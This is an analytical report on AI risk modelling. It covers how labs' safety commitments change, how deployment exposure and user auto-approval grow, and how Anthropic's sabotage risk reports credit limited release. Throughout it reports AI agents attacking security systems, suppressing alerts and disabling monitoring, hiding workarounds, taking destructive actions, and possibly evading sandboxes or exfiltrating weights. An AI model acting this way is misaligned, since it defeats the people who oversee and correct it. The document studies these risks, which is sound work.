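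Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might already be at that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the framework as already under way. Yet on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the model fit for release under the existing framework. It does not appear to have published a new framework by late November.

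Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue where it met new security requirements, and it restarted a large training run four days before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI can argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then. The promise let OpenAI decide whether safeguards were adequate, so outsiders could not have used it to predict how long a halt would last.

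OpenAI presented safety evidence before the release and did not rely on the competitor clause. In one evaluation, it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This supports the benign reading, although OpenAI designed the evaluation itself after an incident it already understood.

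OpenAI also made new commitments in August that go further than the written framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra it monitors every use with tools. Previously it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in. The monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Kydland and Prescott's theory suggests watching a safeguard like this one, because it needs computing power every day, and more as use grows, while the memory of the incident that prompted it fades.

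### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had exceptions, though commentators often call it unconditional. From October 2024, for example, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

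Anthropic also changed a narrower requirement shortly before it took effect. In May 2025, eight days before putting the security standard for its next class of models into force, it revised the standard to exclude theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. The timing fits the theory of time inconsistency, since the requirement had placed little burden on the company while no model needed it.

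Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Version 3.0 also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

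Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not have helped anyone if only Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of proving whether a model had crossed a threshold. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR replied that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

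Anthropic did not cite any finding that its models had become safer, so the benign reading does not fit. Its main argument fits Gan's model better than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals slow down too. Anthropic withdrew the pledge without ever having had to pause under it, so it never tested how its rivals would respond.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after withdrawing the pledge. Six weeks later, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and in the summer it paused some of its riskier training. The new policy makes such decisions harder to forecast because they now depend more on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders and on how far ahead they think the company is. Painter's worry applies here, since a company whose lead shrinks can become less cautious without breaking a promise.

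### Limits on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses by name. That month OpenAI rewrote the policies and removed the phrase, but kept a general rule against using its services to harm people, with weapons development as an example. It said that it wanted principles that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work, such as defensive cybersecurity, fitted its mission. It did not cite new evidence about the safety of its models in military settings. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

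The order of events suggests that customer demand mattered, although the old phrase was also a crude restriction that covered an army's payroll as well as targeting. By removing it, OpenAI opened military settings to deployment, and the remaining rule left much to interpretation. An analyst who had credited the phrase with keeping the model out of military systems would have had to remove that credit after a single edit. Journalists at The Intercept noticed the edit before OpenAI had drawn attention to it.

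In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced much stronger pressure to loosen its restrictions. It had supplied models to the US military but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Both bans limit misuse, and the weapons ban also reduces exposure to misaligned action because it does not permit a model to use force without a person's decision.

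In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court in March, and judges at first disagreed about whether to suspend the government's measures.

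By autumn, the dispute had not been settled on the Pentagon's terms. In late October, a Business Today headline still referred to a "Pentagon blacklist", while reporting that Anthropic had expanded its civilian government business through an agreement with the General Services Administration. So Anthropic had accepted a large, public loss rather than give up two limits.

This is good evidence that a developer can keep a narrow, clearly worded restriction even when doing so harms it greatly. Anthropic had made the two limits part of its public identity, so abandoning them would have harmed it too. One case cannot show how a company would treat a less prominent limit, such as a cap on agent-hours.

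The restriction also protected less than its survival suggests. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though critics questioned how firmly the wording did so. A risk model should give the restriction high credit over those months when estimating the risk from Anthropic's models, but less when estimating the risk from military AI as a whole, because the work could move to another supplier.

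### Evidence of commercial motive

Changes in wording show what a company gave up but rarely why. Reports about safety testing give more evidence of the motive. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* links complaints about the shorter testing with criticism of OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 that month without the usual safety report.

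OpenAI's new framework gave a similar explanation, that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. Both accounts may be true, since a company can automate its tests to release models faster. For a risk estimate, the number and variety of test cases matter more than the number of days. If a company tests for nine days instead of 90 at the same daily volume and finds no failure, its upper bound on the per-use failure rate is ten times higher. Running ten times as many cases a day brings the bound back down, but only for the kinds of failure that the automated tests cover.

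California made a much stronger accusation on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who attributed the Hugging Face attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed attacks.

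In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and open effort to deal with it. No court has ruled on the allegations. Even if the state proves that OpenAI's testing was careless, it would still have to show that commercial pressure was the reason. Because the suit concerns testing inside the company rather than the lifting of limits on customers, its evidence is most relevant to the internal part of the exposure term. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a model itself can cause a restriction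 to lapse.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for the same pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using public documents and news reports. Frimpong coded this material for formal ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, the capacity to escalate concerns, and the outcome. All four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but he concluded that these had less power over releases than their prominence suggested. He calls this ethics suppression. It differs from adopting ethical language for show because the oversight may be sincere and still lose influence as schedules shorten.

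The design cannot establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies under strong competitive pressure that had documented controversies, so he had no company without such pressure for comparison. He coded the documents alone and interviewed nobody. Some of his evidence about Google, including the dismissals of researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, predates the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as a company at risk, which makes it hard to say what evidence would have counted against the theory.

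His distinction between presence and authority is still useful because an analyst can check it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders may approve or reject its advice, with oversight by a board committee. A restriction can therefore lapse even if the advisory group objects.

### What makes a commitment harder to drop

Law can increase the penalties for breaking a promise. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules and cited their own decisions to hold models back.

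California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. Removing a customer cap on an unchanged model does not by itself require a new report. Developers also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models used inside the company, which is unusual among these rules.

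The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law defines a large developer as one with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. Such a fine would rarely outweigh the sales lost to a strict cap. The main deterrent is publicity, because a developer can no longer weaken its framework without giving a reason.

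OpenAI has separated the legal minimum from its wider promises. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under the California law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore fall outside the legal duty to comply, although a false statement about it could still be unlawful.

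The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognized way to show compliance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must judge whether their models' systemic risks, including loss of control, are acceptable, and must not go ahead if they are not. They must also record the foreseeable conditions under which that judgment would no longer hold. Before releasing a change that would undermine the judgment, such as giving a model new tools, a developer must complete a new assessment. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

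The EU code comes closest to what is required for a risk estimate. A developer whose case for acceptable risk relies on a cap has to redo the case before lifting the cap. But the developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and most of the detail goes to the EU's AI Office rather than the public. The code also lets the developer replace the cap with another safeguard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final law dropped that ban and largely followed California's approach, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

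The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing, and the signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, citing its commitments under the accord, gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models and records. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This access makes an unannounced change easier to detect, but the evaluators have no power to prevent one.

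| Rule | If the developer changes its policy | If it widens deployment | Does it fix a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | Report on new or substantially modified models | No, though the developer must follow its current framework |
| EU code of practice | Record the change and inform the AI Office | Reassess first if the change undermines the case for acceptable risk | Partly, since risk must stay acceptable, but safeguards may change |
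| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Disclosure similar to California's | Disclosure similar to California's | No |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | Outside assessment of controls | No |

OpenAI's misalignment reports also rest on a voluntary promise. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, the company promised to disclose cases of misaligned behaviour and published the first six reports. These can help an analyst revise the per-use rate, but no law requires OpenAI to keep publishing them.

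An agreement with a specific authority can bind a developer more tightly than a general disclosure rule. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 when California cleared its restructuring. It requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, but the committee can still approve wider access. California's suit could go further, because the state is asking for a court order that would change how OpenAI operates. If a judge ordered specific limits on testing, OpenAI would have to persuade the court before it could lift them, even if it published a new policy.

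## Measurements of how much AI is used and how freely it acts

Exposure can rise even while a developer keeps every restriction it committed to in writing, because its customers may run its models more each month and supervise them less. To forecast this, an analyst has to break the exposure term into measurable parts.

### The factors of exposure

Consider a pathway in which an agent does harm through one affordance, such as access to a company's live systems. Exposure is then roughly

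E = S × a × u,

where S is the number of sessions per year, a is the share of sessions in which the agent has the affordance, and u is the share of those sessions in which no person approves the agent's actions. For pathways that need long stretches of work, agent-hours are a better unit than sessions.

Suppose customers run 100 million sessions a year and both shares are 20%, so exposure is 4 million sessions. If the number of sessions grows by half and both shares rise to 30%, exposure reaches 13.5 million, more than three times as much. An analyst who tracked only the number of sessions would have expected 6 million.

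Neither share can exceed 100%, so a share that starts at 20% can grow fivefold at most. Over one year, changes in the shares may matter as much as growth in the number of sessions, but over many years most of the growth has to come from more sessions.

Multiplying company-wide averages can also give the wrong answer, because u applies only to sessions that have the affordance. In the example, 20% of all sessions have it and 20% run without approval. Exposure is 4 million if the two are unrelated, but 20 million if they are the same sessions.

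The formula also assumes that reviewers stop every harmful action. If they stop only a fraction c, approved sessions still count at 1 − c, and u + (1 − u)(1 − c) should replace u. With c at 60%, a rise in u from 20% to 40% increases exposure by only 23%, because reviewers were already missing 40% of harmful actions. The per-use rate p must then be the rate for unsupervised sessions.

### Growth in volume

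An AI model can be heavily used while access to it is still restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) put the model's output at 4.5 billion words a day, from more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers. OpenAI kept its waitlist for another eight months. The waitlist held back new developers, but traffic from those already admitted could keep growing.

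Google has since published fairly regular figures for the number of tokens its models process through its API. They come from quarterly statements by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, beginning with Pichai (2025) and continuing in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes the latest. The user counts are for Gemini, Google's chatbot app.

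| Quarter | Tokens per minute through the API | Gemini app users |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 650 million |
| Q4 2025 | 10 billion | 750 million |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 900 million (announced in May) |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 950 million |
| Q3 2026 | 32 billion | 1 billion |

Dividing 32 by 7 gives an annual growth factor of about 4.6, or a doubling every five and a half months. Because Google rounds its figures, the true factor could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 4.9. Until the spring of 2026, Google described the tokens as direct use by customers, but from July it referred only to "our model APIs". If the later figures include some of Google's own use, they overstate the growth in customers' use. But Pichai said in July that Google was short of computing capacity, so demand may have grown faster than token use.

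Other measures grew at very different rates over roughly the same period. The number of Gemini app users grew by a factor of 1.5. Google's cloud revenue doubled, while its revenue from products built on generative models was nearly nine times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *At Google I/O 2026, Sundar Pichai underlines focus on AI agents* (2026) reports that monthly token volume across all Google products rose from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion in the year to May 2026, a factor of 6.7.

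User counts miss changes in how much each person uses AI, because someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who runs a hundred agents all day. Revenue depends on prices, which have been falling for models of a given quality, and Google's cloud revenue includes storage and chip rentals unrelated to its own models.

Token counts are a closer measure of activity, but a model can use many more tokens on the same task if it reasons at length or reads more documents first. The AI news site The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort. It reports that the total more than doubled between announcements in May and June 2025, then grew by only about a third by the autumn. People are very unlikely to have doubled their use in a month. If the tokens in an average API session tripled over the year in which total tokens grew 4.6-fold, the number of sessions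 grew by only about half.

Requests to a model are a better count of uses, though one agent task may involve dozens of requests. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini API requests more than double in five months*, citing The Information, reports that requests rose from about 35 billion in March 2025 to about 85 billion in August. At that pace they would increase eightfold in a year, but the period is too short to extrapolate from and began with a popular new model.

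A reasonable forecast for one year's growth in sessions ranges from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 4.6. Where growth falls in this range greatly affects the value of a restriction. Suppose a cap cuts use of a model by 90% at launch and ends a year later, after demand has grown by a factor in this range. Use would then jump to between 15 and 46 times its capped level at launch. This assumes that demand for the model grows as fast as demand for the company's whole API. Demand for a much better model may grow faster, because customers switch to it from older ones.

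### Agents inside laboratories

Developers publish far less data on their own use of AI. In April 2026 Pichai said that Google's engineers were directing "fully autonomous digital task forces", and in July he said that one team was on track to finish two years of work on the Chrome browser in three months. He gave no number of agents or hours for either claim. Anthropic has published a measure of supervision, the average number of times its staff stepped in during a Claude Code session. It fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest class of tasks doubled.

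The figure shows that supervision per session can fall by almost 40% in four months among people who know the technology well, though fewer interventions may simply mean fewer mistakes. An analyst would still have to ask the developer how many sessions there were and what the agents could access.

### How users loosen their own supervision

The intervention figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only separate tool calls in its API, which customers use to build their own agents. In a tool call, a model runs a program, sends a message or uses some other tool. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of nearly a million API tool calls.

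Claude Code asked for approval by default, but new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Between the two groups, u doubled with no change in the developer's policy.

Some of the increase may arise because people who reach 750 sessions wanted more automation from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also suggests that some people were just adjusting the default to suit their preferences as they learned the product. Heavy users still have a disproportionate effect on a forecast of exposure, because they run so many of the sessions.

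Rapid growth can hide this loosening, because beginners are cautious and use automatic approval less, which lowers the average. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. As the new users gain experience, the average may rise again without any new customers, model or policy.

Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to it as well as the models' abilities. For a pathway that needs half an hour of uninterrupted work, nearly all of the exposure comes from these rare long turns,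 so the median is not a useful measure of it.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time, and an agent that divides a task among several copies of itself finishes sooner, so turns can get shorter while the agent does more on its own.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or 8,000 in every million, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The data therefore suggest that at least 27% of calls had nobody involved, although some customers may review the results later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

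Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so the share without a person rose from 13% to 33%. If complex tasks are also the ones that need powerful tools, multiplying the average values of a and u will underestimate exposure.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

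The study also has some evidence on affordances. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it, running data pipelines and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Agents doing this work are more likely to have access to live systems than agents fixing a bug in a local file, though not every such session touches anything important. If this 1.5-fold increase and the doubling in automatic approval applied to the same customers, their exposure per session would triple.

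Both sets of Claude Code results leave out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is at the keyboard. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. A person is least likely to be approving actions in these sessions, so the true value of u across all use is probably higher than in these results.

### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic's benign explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that beginners check every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Consistent with this, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

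The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports, second-hand, that users approve 93% of permission requests. If most of those approvals were reflexive, dropping the requests would remove little oversight, and a user who watches the whole task instead may notice more.

The same numbers are also consistent with Vaughan's normalization of deviance, in which users would check less after each session that ends well. As with OpenAI's review of applications, a high approval rate cannot show which explanation is right, because careless users would approve most requests whatever the agent did.

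The rise in interruptions per turn is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears, because experienced users' prompts may set off more actions. In the June study, a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If new and experienced Claude Code users differ by the same amount, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an assumption, since expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

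People also interrupted mostly for practical reasons. The largest group, 32%, wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and another 17% stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying attention to the work, but that doesn't show they would have spotted a harmful action that looked like part of it. At ten actions in 45 seconds, they would have had four or five seconds to check each one, and stopping the agent afterwards is too late if the action is irreversible.

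Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts these questions as a form of oversight. They help when the model is confused, but a risk estimate should give them almost no credit against misaligned action, because a model working against its user would have no reason to ask first.

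A company could test which of the two readings is right by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous actions into the sessions of consenting users, then comparing how many of these actions beginners and experienced users stop. If experienced users caught as many while manually approving fewer actions, the benign reading would be right. Until someone runs this experiment, it is prudent to count automatically approved sessions as unsupervised for fast or irreversible harms, and to give some credit for monitoring when the harm would take hours to develop.

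### Commercial instructions and the per-use rate

Growth in use changes E, but new customers also put models in new situations, and a model may behave worse in some of them. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested this with system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model when building a product on it.

Petrova and Burden wrote 32 situations in health care, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the model being tested worked as a sales assistant with a list of products, and the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to hurt the customer. Each situation had five versions of the system prompt, ranging from a neutral one to one that called revenue the only metric and banned caveats that might make a buyer hesitate. One AI model played the customer. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversation from 1 (the assistant protected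 the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

With the most extreme prompt, six of the eight models failed this way in 17% to 41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1, which had the highest rate, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. With the neutral prompt, the average score across all models was 1.08, close to the best possible.

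Harmful compliance was higher in the more serious situations for five of the eight models, and it had no clear relationship to seriousness for the other three. Petrova and Burden describe this lack of added caution as a missing red line. But the serious situations also differed from the minor ones in subject and product, so seriousness itself may not have caused the higher compliance.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, although human raters largely agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.84) and a check for favouritism found almost none. The paper also reports the number of catastrophic failures inconsistently, as about 500 in one place and over 350 in another, and it gives about 500 as the number of transcripts that scored 5 or more. These problems do not undermine the large gap between the neutral and the extreme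 prompts.

These scenarios are far from catastrophic misalignment. The customers were simulated, and each failure would have harmed one buyer or a limited group. No model tried to escape control, gather power or sabotage its developer. Most of the failures were not clearly misaligned actions, since the model was doing what the company deploying it had demanded, against the customer's interests and the developer's wishes. In one transcript that comes closer, Gemini 3 Pro was told to maximize revenue. It recommended a cleaning product that its own reasoning had identified as potentially lethal, then added a fee and a subscription that nobody had requested.

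An analyst therefore can't use 17% or 41% as a per-use rate for serious harm. Claude's clean record isn't evidence of a tiny rate either, because the test had only 160 scenarios. The test is useful because it shows that the same model weights can produce very different behavior depending on who deploys the model and with what instructions.

This affects how much credit a risk model should give a cap on customers. Suppose 1% of sessions under the cap run with instructions that make a harmful action 50 times more likely, and the share rises to 5% once anybody can sign up. The average rate of harmful actions per session then rises by a factor of 2.3. If the number of sessions also grows tenfold, the expected number of harmful actions rises 23-fold. Before applying a failure rate measured among a few vetted customers to the general public, the analyst has to raise it or test the model under worse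 instructions.

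## How developers' risk reports credit limited release

Outsiders have to estimate how freely a model is used, but its developer can see much of the traffic. Since 2025 Anthropic has published its own assessments of the risk from misaligned action, so readers can check how much credit it gives for limited release and what happens to that credit when the limit ends.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues released the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as a trial run that October, with reviews by an internal team and by METR, which is independent. The full text, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), focused on models working inside Anthropic or a major government, where they were likely to have the most powerful affordances. For risks in these settings, exposure means use in a few high-stakes places, and an ordinary customer session, such as planning a holiday,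 adds little to it.

### Eight pathways for Opus 4.6

In February 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, Anthropic assessed eight risk pathways in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. Six involve the company's own systems. The model could deliberately do poor safety research across many tasks, or sabotage a few important experiments. It could plant weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, copy its weights to an outside server, or run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. The other two involve customers. The model could sabotage research at other leading AI developers, or manipulate decisions in major governments. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

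The developer expected a substantial share of the risk to come from internal use. A model is likely to get powerful tools first on the developer's own systems, where large amounts of computing power are within reach and sabotage could most change the course of AI development.

Anthropic graded the mitigating factors for each pathway as weak, moderate or strong, and limits on deployment helped with both outside pathways. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic counted this ban as a weak factor and noted that privacy limits enforcement, although it thought the ban would probably prevent large, long-running projects. It gave moderate credit to governments' caution about new technology, but that caution is the governments' own habit and could fade without any decision by Anthropic.

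Anthropic did not monitor outside use specifically for sabotage, and relied on users and researchers to report strange behaviour. One of its main reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 had no consistent dangerous goal was that a great many customers had used its earlier models without signs of one appearing. It also estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any time. A cap on customers reduces exposure but also removes some of this evidence, so an analyst who credits the cap should be less confident about the per-use rate.

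Inside Anthropic, Claude Code usually shows employees any command that is not on their list of allowed ones. In an appendix, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It wrote that people are not very cautious, probably because almost no review turns up anything malicious. Most employees also approved code changes automatically. Vaughan's normalization of deviance would predict this behavior, and it occurred among people who know the technology unusually well. An approval step of this kind deserves little credit against a model that is trying to deceive its user.

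### Six pathways for Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, the day it gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. This time it assessed only the six internal pathways, saying that the lack of general access reduced the risks from outside use "to the extent that we do not consider them in this report". In the basic model, this means setting E to zero for the two outside pathways, a credit of 100%.

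This was close to reasonable as an assessment of the risk on that date. About 50 organizations had access, and they had agreed to use the model only for defensive security work. Google was one of these partners, and it trains frontier models itself. For the pathway through other AI developers, the limit on use therefore mattered more than the cap on customers, because it did more to keep Mythos Preview out of Google's AI research. But a limit on use is harder to check than a list of customers. Security work can also give an agent access to important code, so a misaligned model might have had some opportunity for sabotage even if every partner followed the rule.

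Anthropic relied on limited release again when it discussed the internal pathways. If one copy of the model became misaligned, it might send other copies whatever had caused the misalignment, or a harmful plan. Inside Anthropic, employees or automated monitors would probably notice these messages. Agents on the open internet could communicate with much less monitoring, but Anthropic considered this risk low because Mythos Preview was "not very widely deployed". It added that any misalignment that spread back into the company would still face internal oversight.

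Anthropic gave almost no credit to restrictions on what Mythos Preview could do internally. Staff used the model heavily, sometimes with little human interaction. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six pathways, and Anthropic concluded that these limits alone could not rule out any pathway. For its most autonomous agents, the company used either sandboxes or classifiers that block risky actions. It had not tested these safeguards against the six pathways and thought the model could probably bypass at least one of the two, so it credited them with only a slight reduction in risk, which is sensible for untested safeguards.

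Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Leaving out two pathways did not lower the rating, because the model was more capable and Anthropic was less sure of its behaviour. In February, Anthropic had counted the model's lack of any inclination to sabotage as a strong factor against deliberately poor research and data poisoning. In April, it counted this as only a moderate factor against both, and downgraded it from moderate to weak against an unmonitored internal copy.

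Because the ratings are verbal, readers cannot tell how much the limited release lowered the estimate. Anthropic has not published how the risk divides between internal and outside use, but suppose that under general release 70% would come from internal use and 30% from outside use. The credit for limited release should then be at most 30% while the limit lasts. General release of this class of model came after 63 days, so the credit over a full year of constant use would be about 5%. No plausible internal share would justify a credit close to the 90% that might be appropriate for a cap on customers if harms were spread evenly over all sessions.

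The same report shows why analysts need figures for exposure as well as rates. Anthropic found that the model was dishonest about having worked around an obstacle, or tried to make the workaround harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At that rate, a billion completions would contain up to 2,000 cases. Anthropic saw no connection between these cases and a hidden goal, but thought that an extreme workaround could amount to one of the pathways in its report, for example by leaving a permanent security weakness.

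### The outside pathways after general release

On 9 June, when Fable 5 went on general release, Anthropic brought back both outside pathways. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives general access as the reason. Anthropic withdrew the credit for the April restriction on the day the restriction ended, so it had not treated the restriction as lasting protection. Using the April assessment as a forecast for the whole year would have been a mistake.

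| Assessment in 2026 | Main model | Pathways assessed | Rating for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, on general release | Six internal, two outside | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview, on limited release | Six internal | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5, released to the public as Fable 5 | The April six, plus the two outside | Very low in the alignment section, low in the summary |
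| August | All models, including one used only internally | Eight | Low |

The system card's alignment section rates the risk as very low, unchanged but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Its executive summary gives the risk as "low", also unchanged. These are different grades on Anthropic's scale, and the rating moved between them in August.

Anthropic gave two main reasons why restoring the pathways did not raise the rating. Opus 4.8 was already on general release with a system card that covered both pathways, and Anthropic found no difference between it and Mythos 5 that would significantly increase the risk. Most of the evidence it cited concerns behavior per use, which was similar in the two models, although Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. In one case, several agents with shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another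 while solving mathematical problems.

The comparison works if customers only switch their existing work from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. But Fable 5 could work independently for longer, so other AI developers probably gave it more work, which raises exposure even if the rate per use is the same.

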